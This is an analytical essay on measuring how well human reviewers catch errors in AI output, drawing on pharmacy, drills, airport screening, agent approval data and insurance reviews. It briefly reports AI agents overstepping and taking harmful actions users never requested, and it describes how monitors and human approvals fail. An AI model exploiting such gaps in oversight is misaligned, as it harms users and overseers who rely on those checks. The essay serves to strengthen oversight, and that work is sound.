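Combining several people's judgments usually reduced their errors, but it did not reduce misses when targets were rare, because a majority vote makes misses more likely when each reviewer misses most targets. If each reviewer independently misses 60 per cent of targets, a majority vote of three misses 65 per cent and a majority vote of seven misses 71 per cent. Two such reviewers miss only 36 per cent if either can block an order. A hospital that adds a second pharmacist should therefore let either one refuse an order, and accept the extra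 false alarms.

A better AI system makes errors rarer, which can make the person checking its output less likely to catch those that remain. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the hospital's pharmacist lets through 1.6 of the four harmful orders that reach her each year. Suppose a new model makes a quarter as many harmful proposals, so only one a year reaches her. If she still caught 60 per cent, 0.4 a year would get through and the hospital would meet its target of 0.5. If her catch rate fell to 40 per cent because she now almost never sees an error, 0.6 a year would get through and the hospital would miss the target.

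Patients would still be much safer than before, because the AI's improvement outweighs the decline in the pharmacist's performance. It would be silly to refuse a better model just to keep her alert. But her decline could cancel out a smaller improvement. If the new model only halved the errors and her catch rate fell to 20 per cent, 1.6 harmful orders a year would get through, the same as before. The hospital can't tell which case applies if it keeps using a catch rate from the old model.

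These catch rates are invented, and the image experiments do not establish how far a pharmacist's catch rate would fall. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial summaries that another AI system had drafted, and could look up individual figures in company accounts. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. This result can't confirm a theory about human attention, but it suggests that the problem could remain if a hospital replaced its human checker with an AI one. Managers can also lower the catch rate, without any change in the reviewers, by giving them less time per order once the system has a good record.

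### Missing information

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted legal documents, argues that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission, even in principle. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, but has to do the legal research again to discover that the draft leaves out a controlling precedent.

Doctors have done better with omissions than this argument suggests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions at about the same rate as factual errors. This finding is compatible with the argument if reviewers can also see the source material, such as the patient's message.

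A hospital that uses a second AI system to look for omissions may still miss many of them. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a known fact in medical notes, then tested whether a language model would score the flawed note below the intact version. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the models succeeded 79 to 94 per cent of the time for added or altered facts but only 50 to 63 per cent for omissions. An automated check could therefore easily earn a good overall score while doing almost nothing to detect omissions such as a missing allergy.

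The models improved when they first listed the facts in the conversation between doctor and patient and then checked whether the note contained each one. Even then, the more sensitive of the two methods detected 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent. This doesn't show that the same procedure would help people, but it is worth trying. For example, a pharmacist who has to find the patient's allergies, weight and kidney function before opening the order would at least have something to compare it with.

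### Comparisons with the better of human and AI

Many other experiments test whether a human and an AI system together outperform the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 such experiments found that the combination did worse on average. It tended to do better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content.

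A well-known trial from the same year fits this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, but the doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it.

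Later work is more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a newer randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other studies that suggest larger benefits when doctors have training or a workflow built for collaboration. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews, conducted in Sweden with 105,934 women, compared AI-supported breast screening with standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Its sensitivity was also higher, at 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists using AI can outperform standard reading, but it can't show that they outperform AI alone because it had no AI-only arm.

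None of these comparisons measures whether the person stops specific harmful errors, which is what a barrier is for. A reviewer can do badly on them and still be a useful barrier. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 orders right, and a pharmacist stops three of the five wrong ones but also rejects four right ones. That leaves 94 orders with the right outcome, one fewer than with the AI alone. If a wrong rejection delays a drug by ten minutes and a wrong approval could kill someone, the hospital should still want her there.

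A person and an AI together can do well even if the person has become a worse barrier. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Readers who would find 71 of the 100 unaided might, with the AI, find 85 of the 90 marked cancers and four of the ten unmarked ones, for a total of 89. Unaided, however, they would have found about seven of the ten that the AI missed. The screening programme may therefore claim that it detects more cancers with AI, but not that its readers catch seven in ten of the AI's misses.

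### Training, warnings and other remedies

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to document. All the doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the damage. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its doctors had training. An organisation can conclude that 20 hours of training does not make reviewers immune to wrong recommendations. The training may still have helped, but the organisation has no measured reduction in failure probability to enter in its safety analysis.

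The evidence for warnings is better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with deliberate errors. One group saw only the model's recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

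This result is promising, and about half the size of the loss that wrong recommendations caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and different groups of doctors. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The traffic light is effectively an alarm that uses three additional AI systems as its detector, rather than just a reminder to be careful. If all three make the same mistake as the first model, the doctor sees a reassuring colour beside a wrong answer and may search less carefully, as the mammography readers did when the AI marked nothing.

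*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations of AI output do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A plausible reason, given by Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the AI has made its prediction, and a persuasive one can raise a doctor's confidence without helping the doctor tell correct predictions from wrong ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* adds that researchers have mostly measured whether a model's diagnosis is correct and neglected how its explanations influence doctors. A pointer to the original record is a safer explanation, because the pharmacist can use it to check the claim instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

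Another common suggestion is that people form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

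So an initial judgment does not prevent people from deferring to the AI later. To measure whether it helps, researchers would have to compare these residents with others who saw the AI's answer from the start. Whether or not it helps, the procedure leaves a record of what the reviewer thought beforehand. A hospital could use this record to find out how often its pharmacists drop a correct objection after seeing the AI's answer. The drawback is that pharmacists have to do most of the work on every order themselves, which the hospital probably bought the system to avoid.

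### How far the results apply

Errors are more common in these experiments than in ordinary use. They affected 22 per cent of the draft messages, 30 per cent of the main set of mammograms in the 2023 experiment, and half the cases in both trials with flawed ChatGPT recommendations. If the hospital's pharmacist reviews 20,000 orders a year and four are harmful, she meets one harmful order in 5,000. Tests of image readers also include far more cancers than screening does. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas the Swedish trial found five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Experimenters have little choice, because at realistic error rates each participant would have to review thousands of cases to meet a single error. But the work on rare targets suggests that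 people may catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use than in the experiments.

Low stakes could bias the results the other way. No patient was harmed when a doctor in a simulation sent a bad reply, and a doctor with a real patient might read more carefully or phone to check. But people who know that researchers are watching may try harder than they would in their normal work. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in AI, which could make them either more sceptical or more trusting.

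The sessions were also short. A doctor who diagnoses six cases in 75 minutes doesn't have time to get bored, or to learn which mistakes a particular system tends to make, as they might over months of use. Such a session also can't show whether clinicians lose skill after long use of AI. Some of these biases raise the measured catch rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured their sizes, so a hospital has to measure its own staff's catch rate rather than adjust a published one by a standard factor.

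Nearly all these reviewers were also doctors. People who approve a software agent's actions or AI-written code see different errors, have different evidence and usually lack a medical professional's training. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a required reliability. In its test on 750 questions about patient records, two agents with almost the same accuracy, 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of cases respectively to reach 76 per cent. The method helps decide which cases a person should see, but the evaluator has to supply a model of human oversight. If the evaluator assumes that reviewers correct every wrong case they receive, the calculated reliability will be too high.

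## Drills and planted-error tests

A hospital that can't use a catch rate from published experiments has to test its own pharmacists. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes a cheap way for chemical plants to test operators who respond to alarms, based on trials at three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia.

A supervisor or engineer picked an operator at random, usually with little warning, and handed over an index card with the name of an alarm and the number of minutes before it would be too late to act. The operator went through the response at the equipment while the supervisor kept time. Anyone who took the right action within the limit passed. The companies ran these drills on all shifts. Each drill took 10 to 15 minutes, plus less than a minute to record the result.

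Bridges and colleagues reproduce the results of 98 drills in their 2026 paper. Operators practiced 12 different responses between 5 and 12 times each, and nobody failed. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes against limits of 10 to 30, and every average was under half its limit. Staff resisted the drills at first but came to like them, partly because onlookers also learned what to do. Such drills can also reveal problems that a written exam would miss, such as a locked valve or a missing wrench.

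However, the card told the operator that there was a problem, so the drills never tested detection. This matters fairly little for someone sitting next to a loud alarm, but detection is most of an AI reviewer's task. A pharmacist who receives a card saying "this order is a tenfold overdose" only has to show that she knows how to reject it. Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't test detection either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Staff at the chemical sites suggested using simulators so that the drills would include detection and diagnosis, and adding some stress and surprise.

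### How much a clean record proves

If an operator fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher failure probability, so clean a record would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Upper bound doubled for stress |
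|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 12 | 22% | 44% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 20% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 98 | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The usual credit of 0.1 requires at least 29 drills without a failure. No company drilled any of the 12 responses more than 12 times, so each response on its own falls well short of that number.

The last column allows for people making more mistakes in a real emergency than in a drill. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate to account for this. If the drills produced no errors, doubling the observed rate still gives zero, so the correction only has an effect if the analyst applies it to the upper bound on the error rate. A plant that does so needs 59 clean drills.

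A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A reviewer who misses 5 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row, so the test would usually reject someone who misses half as many errors as the standard allows. A larger test can allow a few failures, because the upper bound on the miss rate stays below 10 per cent with one failure in 46 tests or two in 61.

### When results may be pooled

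Together, the 98 drills easily support a failure probability of 0.1, even after doubling, but only if they all measured much the same thing. Bridges and Clark allow a plant to pool operators with the same qualifications, and to pool responses with similar actions and time limits. A team that includes many operators should decide which responses belong together, and the plant must choose the combinations of operator and alarm at random.

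Pooling alarm responses into groups greatly reduces the testing needed. In one example, a plant has 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, which makes 2,600 combinations. Testing each combination for ten minutes would take about 430 staff-hours a year. If all the responses form one group, 131 drills are enough, but the plant loses credit for every response if eight or more drills fail (four or more after the allowance for stress). If the responses fall into ten groups, each group needs 91 drills.

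The companies thought pooling was reasonable because operators had responded in the same way to different alarms. But when nobody fails, the results can't show whether some people or some alarms are more likely to produce a failure.

Suppose three of the hospital's pharmacists miss 2 per cent of wrong orders and the fourth misses 30 per cent. Their average is 9 per cent, which qualifies for credit, although patients on the fourth pharmacist's shifts get much less protection than the hospital claims. The same can happen with types of error if the pharmacists catch nearly every wrong dose but few missing allergies. The hospital can use an average to estimate yearly harm, provided it samples people and errors in their real proportions. It should still report each important type of error separately, and each pharmacist too, because one pharmacist's catching 29 errors in a row is very little evidence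 about her colleagues.

### How airports test their screeners

Airports have a method that does include detection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag. Many countries require airports to do this. The screener gets a message after catching or missing the fictional item, and at many airports a screener with too low a hit rate has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Schwaninger and Wales, who studied screener training, trace the idea to Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient.

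The method produces far more data than any drill. At one European airport, 728 screeners met about 1.2 million fictional threats in four years. Roughly 100 threats per screener were enough to distinguish individual screeners' performance with acceptable reliability (0.7, where 1 is perfect), as long as the threats were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90 per cent. The hit rates also predicted the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

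That last result is the best evidence that planted errors measure real skill. But a test can rank screeners correctly and still overstate how well all of them do, so the hospital couldn't take a planted-error score of 95 per cent as the true catch rate just because screeners who scored higher also did better in covert tests.

The main weakness of these images is that some look unrealistic. Screeners who rated a representative sample for Riz à Porta and colleagues found artifacts in 24 per cent. Some screeners have said they spotted a threat because it looked artificial, which raises their scores without making passengers any safer.

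Performance also changes within a shift. CASRA (2018), a security-research centre, describes a study of screeners at working checkpoints whose hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of high workload, and then fell faster the longer they continued. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. A hospital that planted all its errors early in a shift would probably overestimate how many errors its staff catch over the whole shift.

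### A planted-error test for AI review

The first job is to make errors with a known right answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference copy and then making one known change. The hospital could take an old order that two pharmacists have verified separately and change the dose, or remove an allergy from the AI's summary. (The protocol's examples come from organic chemistry, and it says that use in patient care would need validation with clinical cases.)

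The planted errors should copy mistakes that this AI system has made and that the automatic dose check missed. If the system tends to repeat a mistake in its own summary, the planted version has to repeat it too. Otherwise the pharmacist could notice a contradiction that wouldn't be there in real use.

The set of planted errors also needs to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI tools look for them. The best tool caught 71 and the tools together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. The study tested software rather than people, but the result shows how much a score can depend on the mix of errors.

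The tests have to be blind. Pharmacists should know that the hospital runs them, but neither they nor their shift supervisor should know which orders are false. The false orders should arrive at random across all shifts, including the busiest hour, among the normal number of real orders.

Removing a planted error safely is harder in a hospital than at an airport, where the fictional bomb exists only on a screen. If a pharmacist approves a planted overdose, the hospital has to stop it before it reaches a patient, and still let the patient's genuine order through without delay. Suppose the hospital plants 29 errors a year for each of its four pharmacists, 116 in all, and they miss 40 per cent. If the removal software fails one time in ten, about 4.6 planted errors a year will get through, nearly three times as many as the 1.6 real ones that the same pharmacists would miss. If it fails one time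 in a thousand, about 0.05 a year will get through. The hospital should therefore test the removal thoroughly with harmless orders first, and have a second, separate block at the dispensing cabinet.

Scoring requires measuring separately the share of planted errors that the pharmacist missed and the share of correct orders that she rejected. An independent pharmacist has to check a sample of the rejected orders to get the second figure, because some of them will have been wrong. Litvak counted the errors caught but not the correct orders rejected. A catch should count only if the pharmacist gives the right reason and the order actually stops. Otherwise, someone who rejected one order in five at random would appear to catch 20 per cent of the errors.

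Where errors enter the process also affects what the test measures. A hospital can plant some errors before the dose check to test the whole process, and others after it to test the pharmacist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, which gives the risk from the whole arrangement, including flaws that no human sees. It estimates that people review around 50 of the 50 to 100 million transcripts produced each week, or about 0.00005 to 0.0001 per cent. At that rate, even perfect reviewers would catch almost none of the flaws that the monitors didn't send them.

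### Do planted errors flatter the reviewer?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common. The pharmacists in the example normally see one harmful order in 5,000. With 116 planted errors among 20,000 orders, they see one in about 170. If a hospital tests for a month and then stops, the catch rate measured during the test may well overstate the rate afterward.

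The best reply is to keep planting errors. If the hospital continues at the same rate, one in 170 becomes the normal rate in everyday work, and the measured catch rate applies to that work. The planted errors are then part of the barrier, as they are at airports, which use them partly to improve detection. A hospital that cancels the programme to save money should therefore give up the credit as well.

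This reply assumes that looking for planted errors also helps people find real ones. It fails if the pharmacists learn to recognise the planted errors, so the hospital needs to check the test results against real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record what review each AI output received, how severe any defect was, and whether someone found it during review, afterwards or only in production. If there were four harmful orders a year and the pharmacists caught 95 per cent of them, about 0.2 a year would escape. The chance of two or more escaping in one year would be less than one in fifty, so two escapes would be a good reason to distrust the planted-error result.

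The hospital could also vary the planting rate to see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. I think this is worth doing in a large organisation, but in a small one, planting at one in 1,000 yields only 20 tests a year, so it would take many years to detect a change.

### Using the catch rate to qualify an agent

READY, the method of Chatrath and colleagues for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs, has a specific place for these results. In its simplest form, the agent finishes a case, and software either accepts the answer or sends it to a person, depending on the agent's stated confidence. The reliability of the whole system is then:

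reliability = share accepted × success among accepted cases + share reviewed × success of review

In Chatrath and colleagues' test on patient records, Claude Sonnet 5 handled 70.4 per cent of the cases itself and got about 84 per cent of those right. The other 29.6 per cent would have gone to human reviewers, but nobody actually reviewed them. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90 per cent of them correctly, which gives an overall reliability of 85.6 per cent. They say that this is an assumption and that every qualification depends on it. Because accuracy on the accepted cases was always below 90 per cent, the assumption also meant that no system in the test could exceed 90 per cent overall, however many cases it sent to people.

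More usefully, they calculate the lowest review success at which each system would still meet the target of 76 per cent. It is 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5, 80.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 89.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to people that it would have missed the target even with perfect reviewers. Before testing its staff, a deployer can therefore see how well they would need to perform.

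If the deployer measures review success, the method uses the lower end of the confidence range to allow for uncertainty. By the earlier formula, a reviewer for Sonnet 5 would need 8 successes in a row to support the required 67.7 per cent, and a reviewer for GPT-5.6-Luna would need 26. The test cases should be ones the software would send to a person, because those cases are likely to be harder than average.

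Review success can be higher than the catch rate, however, because it also counts cases the agent already got right. Suppose the agent was right in 60 of 100 reviewed cases. A reviewer who leaves those 60 alone and corrects 30 of the other 40 has a success rate of 90 per cent, but has missed one wrong answer in four. That may be acceptable for auditing records, but it would not qualify as a safety barrier against wrong answers.

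### Stop drills

A drill for someone who watches an agent and can stop it should begin before the alarm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the response time into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to the fix. It also warns that a surge of flags could greatly lengthen the total response time.

Suppose the on-call engineer has to cut off an agent's access within 30 minutes. In a stop drill, a tester has a scripted agent use a decoy password, without telling the engineer, and starts timing at that moment. If the monitor takes 6 minutes to raise an alert, the engineer reads it 12 minutes later, and cutting off access takes another 5, the total is 23 minutes. That meets the limit but falls well short of the factor-of-two margin that nuclear experts suggested. A drill in the style of the chemical plants, starting when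 the engineer reads the alert, would have recorded only 5 minutes, well within the limit.

The tester should repeat the drill at night and with twenty other flags in the queue. If the engineer never notices the right flag, the tester should count the drill as a failure, not as a missing result. Some drills should use a harmless event that looks suspicious, where the right decision is to let the agent continue. Otherwise the engineer may learn that stopping is always the safe answer.

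At least some drills should actually cut off access, either on an isolated copy of the system or with a backup process ready. An expired permission can block an engineer just as a locked valve can, and a drill in which engineers only describe what they would do won't reveal it. Six engineers who each do five drills a year produce 30 results, just enough to support a failure probability of 0.1 if nobody fails and the company can justify pooling the results.

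### How often to retest

Bridges and Clark admit that it is hard to agree on how often to repeat a drill. They choose once a year, following the American rules for nuclear operators, and argue that practising one response also helps with similar ones. They say that nuclear operators on this schedule respond correctly within ten minutes at least 90 per cent of the time.

Those operators get far more practice than "once a year" suggests. One nuclear plant gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, including 60 hours spent demonstrating responses to critical alarms. A hospital that runs one ten-minute drill each January can't expect the same result.

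Bridges recommends practising until the failure probability is below 0.1, which may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. He also allows an organisation to switch to expert judgment after the first year or two. This switch seems unwise, because it replaces the strongest evidence with the weakest and may end the drills that produced the good results.

The only figures in this work on how practised responses fade come from the practice formula described earlier. With everything else at its nominal value, it gives a failure probability of about 0.005 for monthly practice, 0.022 for yearly practice and 0.033 for practice every two years. Halving how often operators practise multiplies the failure probability by about 1.5. But the formula is a model, and Bridges and colleagues report no experiment that retested the same operators after different gaps. The formula also gives the same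 failure probability for twelve drills in January as for one a month, which can't be right if skills fade between drills.

An organisation could measure fading by retesting some people after three months and others after twelve. It would need about 140 tests at each interval to reliably distinguish a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent. That is too many for one hospital pharmacy, but a supplier with fifty hospital customers could organise it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-built software, also proposes that reviewers practise the task without the AI and be tested periodically on how many seeded faults they catch unaided. This could reveal a loss of basic skill that good performance with the AI hides.

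Continuous planting makes the choice of interval less important, since the hospital can always use each pharmacist's most recent results. If a pharmacist misses one of her last 29 planted errors, the upper bound on her miss rate rises from about 10 to 15 per cent, and she needs a longer record before the hospital can claim 0.1 for her again.

Some changes should trigger a retest immediately. Chatrath and colleagues require a new qualification when the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of cases it handles changes materially. The pharmacists' results should expire then too. To avoid a period without valid results, the hospital can plant errors in the new model's proposals during a trial, before anyone relies on the model.

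## Records from deployed AI systems

Even a hospital that has never planted an error has a log of the orders its pharmacists approved and rejected. Developers of AI agents have far larger logs of the same kind, because many agents ask permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

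A quarter of interactive sessions also start with approvals switched off. About 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop requesting approval for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People seem to loosen control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News, describing the same Anthropic research, reports that this share passes 40 per cent by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users may be moving from approval to monitoring. But a count of interruptions combines those that prevent harm, such as stopping a deletion, with minor changes of preference, such as choosing a different font.

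### Why approval becomes a habit

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current agents make it hard for people to avoid approving requests without checking them properly, a habit usually called "approval fatigue". The same person has to use the agent and supervise it. To judge a request properly, they must remember the plan, follow what the agent has done so far and foresee what the next command might break, while the agent produces output faster than anyone can read it. So people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is right because it passes its tests. The habit survives because these assumptions are often good enough.

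The paper also claims that supervisors lose the skills they need over time, because people who rarely do the task themselves get worse at judging it. It further claims that a feedback loop can develop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents whose mistakes are harder to see.

The paper is a position paper and reports no new measurements. Anthropic's figures support the paper's claim about fatigue much better than its claim about the loop. Users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so people can be led to push back within the same product. This difference is some evidence for the paper's recommendation to group related actions for review, but not strong evidence, because people often reject a plan because they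 would prefer a different design rather than because it is dangerous.

Anthropic also tested the habit directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Part of that decline may reflect which testers got that far, since those who click quickly reach 50 requests soonest. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, although they knew someone was evaluating them.

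Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped six of the 116 it let through, or about 5 per cent. Using the testers as a second layer behind auto mode would therefore have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, a smaller gain than even their low overall catch rate of 13.6 per cent would suggest.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it has an interest in human review looking bad. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But an AI model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

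The earlier Anthropic page is more cautious. The automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is reasonable, but a company that follows it can't assume its engineers review more carefully than the testers did.

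### What an approval rate can show

The hospital's 300 rejections in 20,000 orders could have included all four harmful orders or none of them. The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code likewise doesn't show how many harmful actions people rejected.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer rejected 20 outputs. At least three very different kinds of reviewer could have produced this log.

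| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

All three have an approval rate of 98 per cent. The general relation is:

rejection rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of right outputs rejected

The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and the right-hand side has three unknowns. Even someone who knows that the error rate is 2 per cent can't calculate the catch rate without also knowing the share of correct outputs rejected.

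A reviewer's rejection rate can sometimes prove that a barrier is failing. If an independent check finds that 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 20 caught at most 40 per cent of the errors. The rate can't prove that a barrier is working, because a reviewer could reach the same rate by rejecting correct outputs.

A falling rejection rate can mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewer has stopped looking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests checking whether review time also falls, or fails to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either sign would make inattention the more likely explanation, but wouldn't prove it.

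### Clinicians who override computer alerts

Hospitals have for decades studied a reversed form of this problem, in which software checks a human's decisions. Prescribing software warns the clinician about an order, and an "override" means that the clinician dismisses the warning. In a review of earlier research, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. These rates would be alarming if most of the alerts were clinically important.

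Nanji and colleagues (2014) went further in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians had overridden 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts, and the researchers judged whether a sample of those overrides was appropriate. About half were. The average concealed an enormous difference between two kinds of alert:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
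|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | about 69 |

A manager who saw only the override rates would have treated these two alerts alike. Clinicians were mostly right to dismiss the allergy warnings, many of which presumably repeated what they already knew, and mostly wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. The last column is the product of the other two, so it depends on the researchers' judgment of which overrides were appropriate. But plausible disagreements about individual cases would not eliminate a gap that large.

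Fatigue explains some overrides, but the main problem seems to be repetition rather than workload. Ancker and colleagues (2017), cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, followed 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. The study found no effect of workload as such, and no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to respond to an alert about a tenfold dose should probably remove useless alerts before it hires more pharmacists.

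### Insurance doctors and the 1.2-second review

The time reviewers spend on each case can reveal a cursory review that their approval rate would not. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which it would cover the procedure. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

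Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that the review happens after treatment. A simple matching rule may not need a doctor, but then Cigna should defend the rule's accuracy. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature adds no protection.

A short review time is good evidence that a barrier is absent, but a long one is only weak evidence that a barrier is present. For example, a pharmacist who keeps an order open for three minutes may have been checking the patient's kidney function or answering the phone.

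Patients sued the insurer Cigna in California in 2023 over its promise that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. A similar case against UnitedHealth, another insurer, concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. A federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims in that case proceed in February 2025. Neither ruling decided whether the human reviews were adequate.

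The UnitedHealth complaint also shows why the true number of errors is hard to find. It alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would produce about 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. Those reversals are serious evidence of wrong denials, but they can't establish how many of the other 99,800 were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of all denials would provide an estimate.

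### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote staff to help when a vehicle needs guidance. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how the arrangement works. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator among them, has about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). With more than 400,000 rides a week, that allows at most about 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per ride, so agents can't be watching each journey, and Waymo doesn't claim that they are. When a car sends a question, an available agent answers it and is then free to help another car.

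The companies' letters to Markey describe quite different working conditions.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Working time | Training and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
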